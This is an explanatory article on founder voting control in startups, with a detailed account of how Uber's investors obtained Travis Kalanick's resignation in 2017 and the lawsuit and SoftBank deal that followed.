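# How Investors Forced Out the Controlling Founders of Uber and WeWork, and What It Shows About AI Labs

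## Founder voting control and the ways around it

A controlling founder can decide a company's shareholder votes or who sits on its board, alone or with reliable allies, often while owning only a small part of the company. Such control spread among large American technology companies in the 2010s. It comes mostly from supervoting shares, which carry several votes each, and from rights to name directors. Critics worry that nobody can remove such a founder, however badly he runs the company.

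Strong voting rights did not keep two well-known founders in their jobs. Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive of Uber, the ride-hailing company, in June 2017, and Adam Neumann resigned as chief executive of WeWork, which rents out shared office space, in September 2019. Kalanick had high-vote shares and the power to fill three board seats. Neumann had even more control. The prospectus for WeWork's planned share offering, quoted in Fortune's *A Mess Any Way You Look at It* (2019), said he had "the ability to control the outcome of matters submitted to the Company's stockholders". Yet each man resigned within weeks or days of large investors turning against him, and shareholders did not vote either of them out. These cases are relevant to AI companies, some of which have founders with similar protections. *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure* (Pollman, 2025) counts AI among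 the innovations that raise new questions about how to let a company grow fast while limiting the dangers of its technology.

*Ousted*, by the law professors Aran and Pollman (2023), describes several departures similar to those at Uber and WeWork. One was that of Parker Conrad, who controlled three of the four board seats at the software company Zenefits when he resigned in 2016. Aran and Pollman count as "ousted" any founder who fortified his control and then chose to resign under pressure, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how often this happens. In an older comparison they cite, 58% of companies with two classes of voting shares had changed chief executive within five years of going public, against 62% of companies with one class, a statistically insignificant difference. Those figures include ordinary retirements as well as forced exits, and many of the chief executives were presumably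 not founders. Still, they are evidence against the idea that extra votes keep a chief executive in office.

### Who can dismiss a chief executive

Many American startups incorporate in Delaware, so its law sets the usual rules. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company or oversees those who do, and it normally acts by majority vote. The board usually appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him. Shareholders elect the directors. By default, the candidates with the most votes win the seats, according to FindLaw's text of the statute. The Delaware Code's *Voting rights of stockholders; proxies; limitations* (2019) gives each share one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise, and this exception is the legal basis for supervoting shares.

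A founder with most of the votes is therefore protected indirectly. Directors can dismiss him, but they have little reason to try, because he can generally remove them, with or without cause, and elect others who will reinstate him. He may not need to call a meeting to do this. The Delaware Code's *Consent of stockholders or members in lieu of meeting* (2017) lets holders of enough votes act by signing a written consent, without prior notice, unless the charter rules this out.

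This protection has a gap that matters most in private companies. A charter can give one class of shares the right to elect its own directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. Venture capital firms, which invest money from pension funds, endowments and others in young companies, commonly buy preferred stock that comes with a board seat. A founder with 60% of all votes could therefore still be unable to remove the investors' directors without cause.

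A founder can bargain for more board seats than the investors have. *Startup Governance* (Pollman, 2019) describes how founders and investors negotiate the size and membership of the board at or before the first round of venture financing, then write the result into the charter or into a voting agreement, a contract in which shareholders promise to vote for each other's nominees. Such agreements are common in venture-funded startups and are the subject of Jill Fisch's *Stealth Governance* (2022). Founders usually lose ground as the company raises more money. In one sample that Pollman cites, they held 34% of board seats after the first venture round and 21% after the second. But a founder who keeps the right to name a majority of directors has a defence that does not depend on how many shares he owns, provided that his nominees stay loyal.

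Delaware law also lets a company's charter give a single director more than one vote. Pollman reports that, in a 2015 count, nine of the ten most valuable private technology companies had supervoting shares. At the tenth, the founder had extra votes on the board.

### How few shares a majority takes

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *e* of a company's shares. Each of his shares carries *k* votes, and everybody else's carries one. He casts *ke* votes and the others cast 1 − *e*, so his voting power is

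*ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*).

He has a majority when *ke* is greater than 1 − *e*. Adding *e* to both sides gives *e*(*k* + 1) > 1, so he needs more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the shares.

| Votes per founder share (*k*) | Ownership needed for a majority | Voting power of a founder who owns 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | more than 4.8% | 69.0% |
| 10 | more than 9.1% | 52.6% |
| 3 | more than 25% | 25.0% |

Founders' high-vote shares usually carry ten votes each, according to Aran and Pollman, but WeWork planned on 20, as did Peloton, the exercise-bike company, and Pinterest, the image-sharing site. With 20 votes per share, a founder can sell or give away 95% of the company and still win every ordinary vote.

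This threshold applies only if everyone else's shares carry one vote each. Early investors often hold high-vote shares too, in which case the founder needs a much larger stake. If other people own a fraction *h* of the company in high-vote shares, his threshold rises to (1 + (*k* − 1)*h*) / (*k* + 1). With ten votes per high-vote share and *h* at 20%, he needs about 25.5% of the company instead of 9.1%.

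When Pinterest went public in 2019, two of its co-founders, Ben Silbermann and Evan Sharp, together owned 11.5% of the equity. If they had been the only holders of its 20-vote shares, they would have had 72% of the votes. They had 13.4%, because almost everyone who had invested before the offering held 20-vote shares too. The other holders then sold faster than the founders did, and by 2022 Silbermann alone had 37% of the votes and a third co-founder, Paul Sciarra, had 33%. Google's founders went from about 38% of the votes at its public offering to 57% a year later. Founders can therefore gain control after a company goes public just by keeping their shares while early investors sell. Silbermann still gave up the chief executive's job in June 2022, after a steep fall in the share price and complaints of discrimination at the company.

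### Why investors agreed to these terms

Venture investors did not always accept this. In the 1980s and 1990s they often controlled the board after a few rounds of financing, and would bring in an experienced manager before the initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. When Google went public in 2004 with two classes of shares, only 3% of IPOs had such a structure. By 2017–2019, Aran and Pollman report, founder-controlled companies with two or more share classes made up 19% of IPOs. The change was sharper among venture-backed American technology companies. Of those that went public in 2017, 67% had supervoting shares, up from 13% in 2010, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Pollman quotes.

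Part of the explanation is that private money became plentiful. Ewens and Farre-Mensa (2019), in *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs*, trace this partly to the National Securities Markets Improvement Act, an American law of October 1996. Under the act, private companies that sold shares under a common federal exemption no longer had to satisfy each state's separate securities rules. The act also let investment funds grow. Before it, a venture fund that wanted to avoid regulation as a public investment company could have no more than 100 investors. According to the NBER's *Regulatory Changes, Private Equity Markets, and the Decline of IPOs*, the act removed that limit for funds whose investors were all "qualified purchasers", meaning individuals with at least $5 million in investments or institutions with at least $25 million.

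To isolate the law's effect, Ewens and Farre-Mensa compared older startups with younger ones before and after 1996. Older startups need large sums, so they had the most to gain from the law. They became more likely to raise money from out of state, and their ability to raise large rounds grew more than that of younger startups. Both effects were strongest in states whose rules had differed most from the common pattern, which makes the internet boom that began at about the same time a less likely explanation. Ewens and Farre-Mensa do not claim that the law alone produced the growth in private capital, or that it caused the decline in IPOs.

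Private funding for late-stage startups grew from $1.3 billion in 1995 to $33.0 billion in 2015. In the later years, more than 60% of it came from private equity funds, corporations, mutual funds and hedge funds rather than traditional venture capital. Of the startups that first raised venture money in 1994, 26% went public within seven years. That share fell to 2% for the 2000 cohort and stayed near that level for later ones. Companies that did go public took about seven years to do so, up from about four in the 1990s.

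Founders used the change to keep more of their companies. Their average stake a year after the first financing round rose from about 50% in the early 1990s to nearly 70% for companies first financed in 2015. Over the same period, investors increasingly gave up redemption rights, which let them exit by forcing a company to buy back their shares after a set time. Only 15% of first rounds included these rights in 2016. *Private or Public Equity?*, a later paper by Ewens and Farre-Mensa, adds that founders raising their first venture round had also become more likely to control the board.

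Ewens and Farre-Mensa also tried to test whether founder control itself delays IPOs. They used swings in the assets of local public pension funds, which supply venture money, to identify cases where founders kept larger stakes for reasons unrelated to the quality of their companies. A stake one percentage point larger lowered the chance of an IPO or a sale within seven years by 1.8 percentage points. This is the weakest part of their evidence, since the method stops working when they leave out California, home to 46% of the startups in the sample. The direction of the effect is still what one would expect, because founders tend to want to keep control, while venture funds, which typically last ten years, need to sell.

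Competition among investors also strengthened founders' position. Starting a software company had become cheap, and good startups could choose their investors. Pollman points out that a venture firm wants to take part in the founder's next round and to win deals with other founders, so it is at a disadvantage if it is known as a strict monitor. Bill Gurley, a partner at Benchmark, which backed Uber early and later sued Kalanick, described directors who used to storm into boardrooms to demand financial responsibility. "If you get a reputation like that you won't win the next deal," he said in 2018.

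Aran and Pollman suggest a further reason why investors kept buying shares in public offerings. These investors can spread their money across many companies, so the gains from one Google can cover the losses on several disappointing companies. They can also expect that even an entrenched founder may lose power if things go badly enough. On this view, accepting founder voting control was a smaller concession than it looked. The explanation is plausible, but Aran and Pollman offer it as an interpretation and do not test it.

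### Formal and informal vetoes

Investors who give up voting control usually keep some formal vetoes, which are rights in law, charter or contract to block a decision. Holders of preferred stock can often block a liquidation, a change to the charter, new debt or a change in the size of the board. Some late-stage investors can block an IPO. These rights cover specified decisions and usually do not extend to how the chief executive runs the business day to day.

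These rights can also fail because of how they are worded. Pollman recounts a 2002 dispute over Juniper Financial, an online bank, in which Benchmark and the other early investors believed they could veto a new financing on poor terms. Juniper structured the financing as a merger, which their veto rights did not clearly cover. A Delaware court read those rights narrowly and refused to stop the deal, and the early investors' combined stake fell from 29% to 7%.

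An informal veto is the power to stop a decision by making it too damaging for the person who decides, even without a right to block it. Much of the power in startups works this way. Aran and Pollman write that boards seldom hold contested votes and that venture investors often get more influence from their ability to withhold the next round of money than from their votes. An existing investor who declines to put in more also sends a bad signal to every other possible backer. A founder in that position keeps all his legal rights but may decide that using them would ruin the company and his own fortune.

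An informal veto is weak because it depends on circumstances and on the founder's own calculations. Investors normally provide money in stages so that they can stop if the company disappoints, but Pollman notes that this discipline disappears when other investors are eager to step in. The cheap capital that won founders their voting control in the 2010s also weakened investors' main leverage against them while it lasted. A founder who has ample cash or does not mind the losses can hold out.

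Four ways of applying such pressure recur in the Uber and WeWork cases. Public pressure from the press, staff, customers or investors damages the founder's reputation and can reduce sales and drive employees away. Lawsuits cast doubt on the founder's rights, including rights to fill board seats, and can force a settlement well before any judgment. Financing leverage is the power to withhold, delay or attach conditions to money a company needs, and it grows as the company's runway (how long its cash will last) gets shorter. IPO conditions are changes that prospective shareholders or the banks arranging the sale demand before a company can go public. Fortune's *WeWork Cuts Power of Founder Adam Neumann* (2019) reported that WeWork reduced its founder's voting power in September 2019 to revive its faltering IPO.

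## Uber, 2017: how five investors obtained Travis Kalanick's resignation

Kalanick did not own enough of Uber to win a shareholder vote by himself. In the summer of 2017 he held about 10% of the stock and 16% of the votes, according to Benchmark's *Verified Complaint* (2017), which the venture firm filed against him seven weeks after he resigned. Benchmark had 13% of the stock and 20% of the votes. Kalanick relied mostly on his board rights, which were stronger than any investor's but protected him only while two colleagues stayed loyal to him.

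### What Kalanick controlled

As at Pinterest, early investors also held high-vote shares, so Kalanick's extra votes gave him little advantage over them. The table combines Benchmark's figures for Kalanick with the five investors' figures for themselves, from their letter of 20 June 2017. Fortune's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019) reproduces the letter in full.

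| Holder | Share of stock | Share of votes | Votes relative to stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalanick | 10% | 16% | 1.6 |
| The five investors, including Benchmark | 28% | 40% | 1.4 |
| Everyone else | 62% | 44% | 0.7 |

Kalanick's most important allies were Garrett Camp, Uber's co-founder and chairman, and Ryan Graves, its first employee and head of global operations. In its IPO prospectus two years later, Uber (2019) listed stakes of 6.0% for Camp and 2.4% for Graves. If they had the same stakes in June 2017, and as many votes per share as Kalanick, the three men together had about 29% of the votes. The true figure was probably a little higher, since Graves and Camp's company both sold shares between June 2017 and the prospectus. The three could not outvote the five investors without help, and the five needed another tenth of the votes for a majority.

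Kalanick was stronger on the board. Until June 2016 it had eight voting seats, and a voting agreement among the main shareholders set out who filled them. Benchmark, the investment firm TPG and Camp's company each named one director, and the chief executive had a seat. Whoever held most of the Class B common stock chose the other four, one of whom had to be independent. Kalanick owned about 35% of that class, and Benchmark alleged that he and his allies controlled the class. As long as they agreed, they could fill six of the eight seats.

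On 23 May 2016 an Uber officer asked directors and investors to approve three more board seats, all to be filled by people Kalanick chose. Benchmark signed about a week later. The new seats strengthened his position because the right to fill them belonged to him personally. He would lose the chief executive's seat if he lost the job, and the Class B seats depended on his allies, but he could keep naming these three directors regardless. Benchmark believed that the change to Uber's charter would have failed without its votes. It later said that Kalanick had obtained its consent by fraud, which he denied. Whether or not there was fraud, Benchmark's consent was consistent with the way investors competed to please founders.

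"Voting control" is therefore a loose description of what Kalanick had. On a full board of eleven, he could expect six votes: his own, Camp's, Graves's and those of the three directors he could appoint. If either Camp or Graves turned against him, he would lose his majority. In June 2017 he had not yet filled the three seats, so the board had at most eight directors, and he and his two allies would have lost five to three if all the others had opposed them. But he could have filled the seats quickly, since he appointed himself to one of them two days after he resigned.

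The five investors had 40% of the votes, but only Benchmark had the right to name a director, and the voting agreement prevented those who had signed it from electing a new board. So Kalanick controlled Uber, but only as long as his allies supported him.

### The scandals of February to June 2017

On 19 February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published a blog post saying that her manager had sexually harassed her and that the human resources department had responded to her complaints with indifference or retaliation. The post spread widely, and Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and his law firm, Covington & Burling, to investigate its workplace.

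In the same month Waymo, the self-driving car company that began as a division of Google, sued Uber for stealing trade secrets. Uber had agreed in 2016 to buy Otto, a new company founded by the former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski, at an estimated cost of $680 million. Waymo alleged that Levandowski had downloaded 14,000 confidential files before leaving Google. Uber kept him on for three months after the suit began, then dismissed him on 26 May, after a judge ordered it to obtain his cooperation or fire him. The judge also asked federal prosecutors to look into possible theft. Uber eventually settled for $245 million, according to *Appellant's Reply Brief* (Barry, Kairis and Evans, 2019), written for a shareholder who sued Uber's directors over the Otto purchase.

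A video then showed Kalanick berating an Uber driver who had complained about falling pay, and he apologised and promised to seek "leadership help", Fortune (2017) reported. In March the New York Times revealed Greyball, a tool Uber used to identify users who might be police or city officials and show them imaginary cars, or none, so that they could not catch its drivers. American prosecutors issued subpoenas over it. In June reporters disclosed that an Uber executive had obtained the medical records of a woman whom an Uber driver had raped in India in 2014. The woman alleged that Kalanick had seen the records and speculated with colleagues that she was lying to help a competitor.

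Covington's lawyers carried out more than 200 interviews and collected over three million documents. Uber published their recommendations on 13 June. The first was to "review and reallocate the responsibilities of Travis Kalanick". Others called for more independent directors, an independent chairperson and a board committee to oversee the company. The board agreed to adopt all of them, as Benchmark later reminded Uber's employees in a letter reproduced in *Read Benchmark's Letter to Uber Employees Explaining Why It's Suing Former CEO* (Marinova, 2017). By 13 June, Uber had dismissed more than 20 people, and Emil Michael, one of Kalanick's closest deputies, had resigned.

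A boating accident in late May had killed Kalanick's mother and badly hurt his father. About a week before he resigned, Kalanick announced a leave of absence to mourn her and to work on his leadership so that he could return as "Travis 2.0", according to WNYC's *Uber Co-Founder Travis Kalanick Resigns Under Pressure As CEO*. Covington had recommended reducing his role, not dismissing him.

### The letter and the meeting in Chicago

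Fortune (2017) reported that Gurley, who sat on Uber's board for Benchmark, led the effort to remove Kalanick and found four other large shareholders to endorse a letter asking him to resign. They were the venture firms First Round Capital, Lowercase Capital and Menlo Ventures, and the mutual fund company Fidelity Investments. Menlo helped write the letter, according to a source close to the firm.

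On Tuesday 20 June, Kalanick was in Chicago to interview candidates for executive jobs, although he was on leave. Two other Benchmark partners, Matt Cohler and Peter Fenton, came to his hotel unannounced and gave him the investors' demands, which included his resignation by the end of the day. He balked, according to *Inside Travis Kalanick's resignation as Uber's CEO*, Isaac's New York Times account of the meeting.

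The letter was titled "Moving Uber Forward". The investors thanked Kalanick for his "vision and tireless efforts", listed the scandals and warned that Uber's business and reputation would go on eroding, to the detriment of everyone with a stake in it, "including you". They asked him to:

- resign as chief executive "immediately and permanently";
- keep one of his three board seats for himself and fill the other two with independent directors who had the support of every existing director;
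- back a search for a new chief executive, run by a board committee with an independent chairperson and including representatives of senior management and of the drivers;
- have Uber hire an experienced chief financial officer at once, after more than two years without a properly qualified one.

The investors did not ask Kalanick to leave the board or give up any shares. They also did not say in the letter what they would do if he refused, and did not mention a lawsuit, a shareholder vote or future funding.

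The investors made their threat to go public separately. Mike Isaac, the reporter who broke the story, said on public radio the next morning that Kalanick's voting power left the decision to him, but that the investors told him they would go public unless he seriously considered stepping down (WFAE, *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick Resigns*, 2017). Kalanick's lawyers gave a harsher version in August. In court papers quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Former Uber CEO Travis Kalanick Fires Back At Investors In Fraud Lawsuit*, they wrote that the Benchmark partners handed him a draft resignation letter and gave him hours to sign it "or else Benchmark would start a public campaign against him". Benchmark said in its own complaint that, because of the promises Kalanick made that evening, it refrained from joining other large shareholders "in taking action publicly to remove Kalanick as CEO". The two sides were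 by then fighting in court and disagreed about nearly everything else, so the overlap between their accounts is good evidence that the investors did threaten to go public.

Benchmark also said it had held back from suing him for fraud. Kalanick may not have known on 20 June that he risked such a suit. His lawyers pointed out that the investors had not accused him of fraud in their letter, which the published text confirms, and said that Benchmark first made the accusation in its August complaint.

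Kalanick spent hours arguing with some of the investors and consulted at least one Uber director, according to BloombergQuint's *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick Quits Under Pressure From Investors* (2017). According to his court papers, as reported in Fortune's *Uber Co-Founder Travis Kalanick Calls Benchmark Lawsuit a 'Fabrication'* (2017), he also insisted on removing a passage that suggested the resignation letter was a "contractual undertaking". He signed the revised version that evening.

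In the document he signed, Kalanick resigned with immediate effect. He promised that two of his three board seats would go to independent directors and that he would amend the voting agreement to reflect this. The investors had wanted to require every existing director to approve these appointments, but the signed version required approval from all but one.

Kalanick said in a public statement that he had accepted the investors' request so that Uber would not "be distracted with another fight". The board called his resignation "a bold decision and a sign of his devotion and love for Uber". The decisive meeting took place in a hotel, between Kalanick and two representatives of the investors, although the publisher of Isaac's book *Super Pumped* (2020) describes the episode as a "boardroom coup". The investors needed Kalanick's signature because they could not be sure of winning a vote.

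### Why he resigned

Lack of money did not force Kalanick out. Uber had $6.24 billion in cash at the end of 2016 and $4.39 billion at the end of 2017, so it probably had about $5.3 billion when he resigned in June. Its operating loss for 2017 was $4.08 billion. Even if all the loss had been cash, $5.3 billion would have lasted almost 16 months. By Uber's adjusted measure of its losses, which leaves out items such as legal settlements and pay in shares, it would have lasted about two years. Lenders had little leverage either, because only $87 million of the $4.0 billion of debt that Uber listed at the end of 2017 was due within a year.

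Uber was losing billions a year and would need outside money again, so the investors had reasons to want a chief executive who could raise it or take the company public. One reason was that Uber had borrowed $1.7 billion in 2015 from lenders who could exchange their notes for shares at a discount to the IPO price. That discount grew over time from 18% to 30.5%, at the other shareholders' expense. Isaac suggested in his radio interview that a more traditional chief executive might suit an IPO better. This helps to explain why the investors wanted Kalanick out, but does little to explain why he agreed to go that night. Uber did not go public until May 2019, and neither side described a threat to withhold funds, so financing leverage was at most a minor factor in his decision.

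The threat of publicity is the best-supported explanation for Kalanick's resignation. He had already lived through four months of terrible headlines, but a public campaign would have revealed that holders of 40% of the votes wanted him gone. That would have given the executives he was in Chicago to recruit good reason to turn Uber down, and forced his fellow directors to take sides in public. A long fight could also have destroyed a good part of his fortune. The investors described Uber as a $70 billion company, which made his stake worth about $7 billion on paper. No source records Kalanick weighing these risks, but doing so would fit his remark about avoiding "another fight".

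His opponents had a similar amount at stake. Kalanick's lawyers said that he had turned Benchmark's $12 million investment into more than $7 billion, and accused the firm of ingratitude and of organising a secret campaign. Benchmark told Uber's employees that it had acted from "deep conviction", that failing to act would have meant endorsing unacceptable behaviour, and that it was sorry to have taken so long. It had publicly supported Kalanick for some time before turning against him. By June, both the firm's principles and its financial interest favoured his resignation, so its conduct cannot show which mattered more.

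The largest gap in the story is whether Kalanick had also lost his allies. The news site Axios reported at the time that the investors needed Camp and Graves to force him out. SiliconANGLE (2017) inferred that at least one of them had probably sided with the investors, but acknowledged that this was unclear. The rough estimate above fits the Axios report, since it gives Camp and Graves about 13% of the votes, enough to take the five investors past half. On a full board, losing either man would also have cost Kalanick his majority. If he learned during those hours that one of them would not back him, he had little power left to resist. Even doubt about their support might have been enough to make him resign, since he had only until the end of the day to find out.

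The evidence that staff pushed Kalanick out is weaker. Dismissals and resignations had left Uber short of senior managers, and the investors complained that it would not hire or keep experienced executives. But his resignation surprised employees, according to WNYC, and there is no record of staff threatening to leave if he stayed.

Kalanick attributed his resignation mainly to grief. His lawyers called the visit an "ambush" that came less than two weeks after his mother's funeral, and wrote that "given his emotional state" he relented. They had an interest in saying so, because the filing was part of a dispute over whether his promises were valid. But he had already mentioned "this difficult moment in my personal life" in his statement on the night he resigned, before any lawsuit, and he had just begun a leave of absence to mourn. He might well have resisted the same letter more strongly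 three months earlier or later. Still, he was composed enough to consult a director, strike out a clause he disliked and obtain a softer rule for the two board seats.

Kalanick also lost less than the word "ousted" suggests, because he kept his shares, his votes and a place on the board. Gurley, who had organised the letter, left the board on 21 June and Cohler took his place. The next day Kalanick gave up the chief executive's seat, as he had to, and appointed himself to one of the three seats he had gained in 2016. When he received an amended voting agreement with the promised rules for the other two, he replied by email that he was "not ready to sign". He later argued, according to Axios' *Travis Kalanick hits back at Benchmark in Uber lawsuit reply*, that his promises about those two seats did not bind him, because no other party to the voting agreement had signed the document and he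 had received nothing in return.

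## Uber, 2017–2018: the Benchmark lawsuit and the SoftBank deal

Kalanick still had 16% of Uber's votes and a board seat, and because he had not signed the amended voting agreement, he kept the right to fill two more seats. He could once have expected six votes on a full board of eleven, but a new chief executive would take one of them. If he filled both seats and Camp and Graves supported him, he would have five votes and need only one more director to win a vote on who should run Uber, or on whether he should return.

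### The case against Kalanick

Benchmark sued Kalanick on 10 August 2017 in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes. The firm accused him of fraud, breach of contract and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty of directors and officers to act loyally towards a company and its shareholders. It alleged that he wanted to pack the board with allies, escape scrutiny and eventually get his job back. Somerville (2017) pointed out in *Uber battle escalates as investors try to intervene in Benchmark lawsuit* that venture firms very rarely sue the founders they have backed.

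The fraud claim concerned the three board seats that Benchmark had approved in 2016. Benchmark argued that, under Delaware law, a shareholder's consent is valid only if the shareholder had all the information relevant to the decision. It said Kalanick had a duty to supply that information, particularly as he stood to gain personally from the new seats. Benchmark alleged that he had instead hidden serious misconduct, so its consent was void and the seats had never properly existed. If the court had agreed, Uber's board would have shrunk from eleven seats to eight, and Kalanick would have had to leave it, since he had appointed himself to one of the three.

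Benchmark's best evidence concerned the Otto purchase. In March 2016 Uber hired forensic investigators to find out whether Levandowski and four colleagues had kept files belonging to Google. On 11 March, according to Uber's answers in the Waymo case, Levandowski told Kalanick and others that he had five discs of Google information. Benchmark said it knew about neither the discs nor the investigators' interim findings when it signed the consent about eleven weeks later. It had less evidence that Kalanick had deliberately concealed the other scandals. According to Axios, his lawyers complained that Benchmark made many of its fraud allegations on "information and belief", a phrase for claims that a party thinks are true but cannot yet prove.

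The contract claim was a fallback. If the court upheld the three seats, Benchmark wanted it to enforce Kalanick's 20 June promise about the two vacancies.

Benchmark also asked the judge to stop Kalanick from filling the vacancies while the case went on, and to discount his own vote on the board. In a further filing on 24 August, covered in Fortune's *Benchmark Ratchets Up Fight Against Uber Co-Founder Kalanick* (2017), it cited reports that his behaviour had led candidates for chief executive to withdraw. Kalanick's lawyers replied that the board was managing perfectly well. According to Fortune, they said that such an order would "silence and sideline" him and give Benchmark nearly everything it hoped to win from the case. They also argued that the court should not hear the case, because the voting agreement required the parties to take disputes to arbitration, a private hearing before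 a neutral decision-maker. They said Benchmark itself had originally threatened to go to arbitration.

### Pishevar's campaign against Benchmark

Other investors defended Kalanick. The day after Benchmark sued, Shervin Pishevar, an early investor and former observer on Uber's board, sent Benchmark a letter that Ron Burkle and Adam Leber also signed. Nusca (2017) published the text in *Read the Letter Uber Shareholders Sent Benchmark*. The three accused Benchmark of holding Uber "hostage to a public relations disaster" in June and of now making it harder to raise money and hire a chief executive. They asked the firm to give up its board seat and sell at least 75% of its shares, and said they had buyers ready. They valued Benchmark's stake at $8.4 billion, so 75% of it would have cost about $6.3 billion.

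Pishevar sent a second letter within days, accusing Lowercase Capital, one of the five investors behind the June letter, of helping Benchmark undermine Uber. On 24 August his partnership and another investor, Stephen Russell, asked the court to let them join the case to oppose Benchmark. They called Benchmark's suit an attempt to take control of Uber's board.

The campaign failed in its stated aim. Benchmark kept its board seat, and its partner Matt Cohler was still a director when Uber went public in 2019. Pishevar's firm had no seat, and there is no public evidence that he represented more than a small fraction of the votes. But he showed that investors were divided, which weakened Benchmark's claim to be acting for all of them. Uber's other six directors did not take Benchmark's side either. BuzzFeed News quoted them as "disappointed that a disagreement between shareholders has resulted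 in litigation" and reported that they wanted a quick settlement. Kalanick's lawyers overstated the directors' position when they described it as a rejection of the suit.

### The order sending the case to arbitration

On 30 August, Judge Samuel Glasscock ruled from the bench that the dispute should go to arbitration first. He had to decide whether an arbitration clause in the voting agreement could also cover the change to Uber's charter, a separate document. He concluded that Uber had changed the charter to carry out the voting agreement, and that Kalanick had a respectable argument for treating the two together, according to iNFOnews' *Investor suit against former Uber CEO moved to arbitration*.

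Glasscock paused the suit rather than dismissing it. He said he would revisit it if a shareholder who had not signed the voting agreement came forward, according to Courthouse News' *Investor Ordered to Arbitrate Claims Against Ex-Uber CEO*. He did not rule on whether Kalanick had committed fraud. He also did not grant Benchmark the temporary order it wanted, so Kalanick could still fill the two seats.

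This was a clear win for Kalanick. Benchmark had obtained his resignation largely by threatening publicity, and the rest of the dispute would now be private. The suit was still useful to Benchmark. While the claim was pending, Kalanick could not be sure of keeping any of the three seats, including his own. Benchmark could also offer to drop the claim in return for something else, and it soon had the chance to do so.

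### The Burns and Thain appointments

Dara Khosrowshahi, previously head of the travel company Expedia, became Uber's chief executive in September. On 28 September, Uber and the bank Goldman Sachs proposed removing early shareholders' extra votes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Uber power struggle rages on* (2017). The board was due to vote on changes to Uber's governance on 3 October.

Kalanick filled both vacancies on the Friday, appointing Ursula Burns, the former chief executive of Xerox, and John Thain, who had led the investment bank Merrill Lynch. He said the board was considering a proposal to "dramatically restructure" itself and should be at full strength to discuss it (Dave, 2017, *Uber's Kalanick reignites power struggle, names two to board*). Uber said the appointments came as a "complete surprise". Engadget (2017) reported that they brought the board to eleven members.

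Kalanick had not sought the other directors' approval for Burns and Thain, though he had promised in June that he would. But both were experienced and had no obvious ties to him, and their later roles suggest that they were more than placeholders for him. By 2019 Thain chaired the committee that oversaw Uber's accounts and fraud controls, and Burns and Benchmark's Cohler were also members.

The appointments did not stop the plan to end the extra votes, but they showed everyone else at Uber that Kalanick could still act without warning, which gave them a reason to settle with him.

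### What SoftBank bought

The settlement came with an investment from SoftBank, the Japanese technology group that also backed WeWork. In November 2017 Kalanick and Benchmark agreed on board seats, which cleared the way for the deal, according to PYMNTS's *SoftBank Buys Uber Shares At A Discount*. SoftBank and its partners then offered to buy shares from existing holders at a stated price (a tender offer). The offer closed on 28 December, and the whole deal was completed in January 2018.

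The investors paid two prices. Uber disclosed in its prospectus that they bought 242.9 million existing shares at $32.97 each, or about $8.0 billion. SoftBank took 200.8 million of these for $6.6 billion. Fortune (2017) reported that they also bought about $1.25 billion of new stock from Uber at $48.77 per share, the price investors had paid in the previous round. Existing holders who sold therefore received 32% less per share than Uber did. *Benchmark Capital drops lawsuit against ex-Uber CEO Kalanick* (Vengattil, 2018) reported that the lower price valued Uber at $48 billion, down from $68 billion.

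Several changes to Uber's governance depended on the deal closing, including an expansion of the board to 17 seats and an end to supervoting shares, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Uber completes sale of $9.3B in stock led by SoftBank*. Benchmark and Kalanick were also to end their legal fight once the deal closed. Business Insider's *Benchmark has dropped its lawsuit against Travis Kalanick* reported that on 25 January Benchmark dropped the suit "with prejudice", meaning it can never bring the same claims again.

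| | What Benchmark sought in August 2017 | What the deal provided |
|---|---|---|
| Kalanick's own board seat | He leaves the board | He stayed |
| The three seats created in 2016 | Abolish them, or make two subject to other directors' approval | He kept them, with board approval for two |
| Size of the board | 8 | 17 |
| Supervoting shares | No demand | One vote per share |

Benchmark thus got roughly its fallback position on Kalanick's three seats, but the seats mattered less on a larger board. They went from 27% of an 11-member board to 18% of a 17-member board. With Camp and Graves, Kalanick could now expect five of the 17 votes. SoftBank could name two directors, and the board itself would choose five independent directors and an independent chairperson.

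Ending supervoting shares reduced the voting power of Kalanick's opponents as well as his own. Based on mid-2017 holdings, one vote per share would have cut his voting power from 16% to 10%, Benchmark's from 20% to 13%, and the combined power of the five investors behind the June letter from 40% to 28%. Later investors and staff with ordinary shares gained voting power. A group like the one that confronted Kalanick in Chicago would have needed more members to make the same threat.

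### Why both sides settled

Uber did not urgently need SoftBank's money, and only about a seventh of the $9.3 billion went to the company. The rest went to shareholders who sold their shares. There was no public market for those shares and Uber restricted private sales, but it waived some of the restrictions for the tender offer. Benchmark, TPG, Camp's company, Graves and Kalanick all sold shares, so most of the people who could have obstructed the deal stood to receive cash from it. The offer of cash to shareholders probably gave SoftBank and its partners more leverage than the new money for the company did.

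Kalanick sold about $1.4 billion of stock, which would be about 42 million shares at the tender price. According to the Sunday Observer (2018), he sold less than a third of his holding and kept about $3 billion of stock. Business Insider reported that he had never sold Uber stock before.

Uber did not disclose how much Benchmark sold. Benchmark held 13% of Uber's stock in August 2017 and 11.0% in March 2019. If shares were counted the same way for both figures, it sold no more than about a sixth of its stake in that time, far less than the 75% that Pishevar had demanded.

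Competition gave both sides another reason to agree. Jay Kahn, whose firm owned Uber shares and did not sell, told Fortune that SoftBank might otherwise have put "a significant amount of capital" into Lyft, Uber's main American rival. Kalanick had wanted SoftBank as an investor, and his agreement to the deal helped keep its money out of Lyft.

The lawsuit's contribution is harder to measure. In August, Pishevar had alleged in a letter published in Axios' *Uber shareholder lashes out at Benchmark in new letter* that Benchmark was threatening to block investments while it bargained over board seats. He was hostile to Benchmark, but the accusation is believable because the final deal combined an investment, a bargain over board seats and the end of the suit. After losing the only ruling in the case, Benchmark used the unresolved claim to obtain a limit on Kalanick's appointments that it had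 failed to get from him in June. It probably could not have done so without SoftBank's offer, because until then Kalanick had little to gain from settling.

After the deal, Kalanick kept his right to name three directors until May 2019, when Uber went public with a single class of shares and the voting agreement ended. By then SoftBank was the largest shareholder, with 16.3%. Its two board seats were still empty because the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States had not yet approved them. SoftBank had also given a third party its votes above 9.9%.

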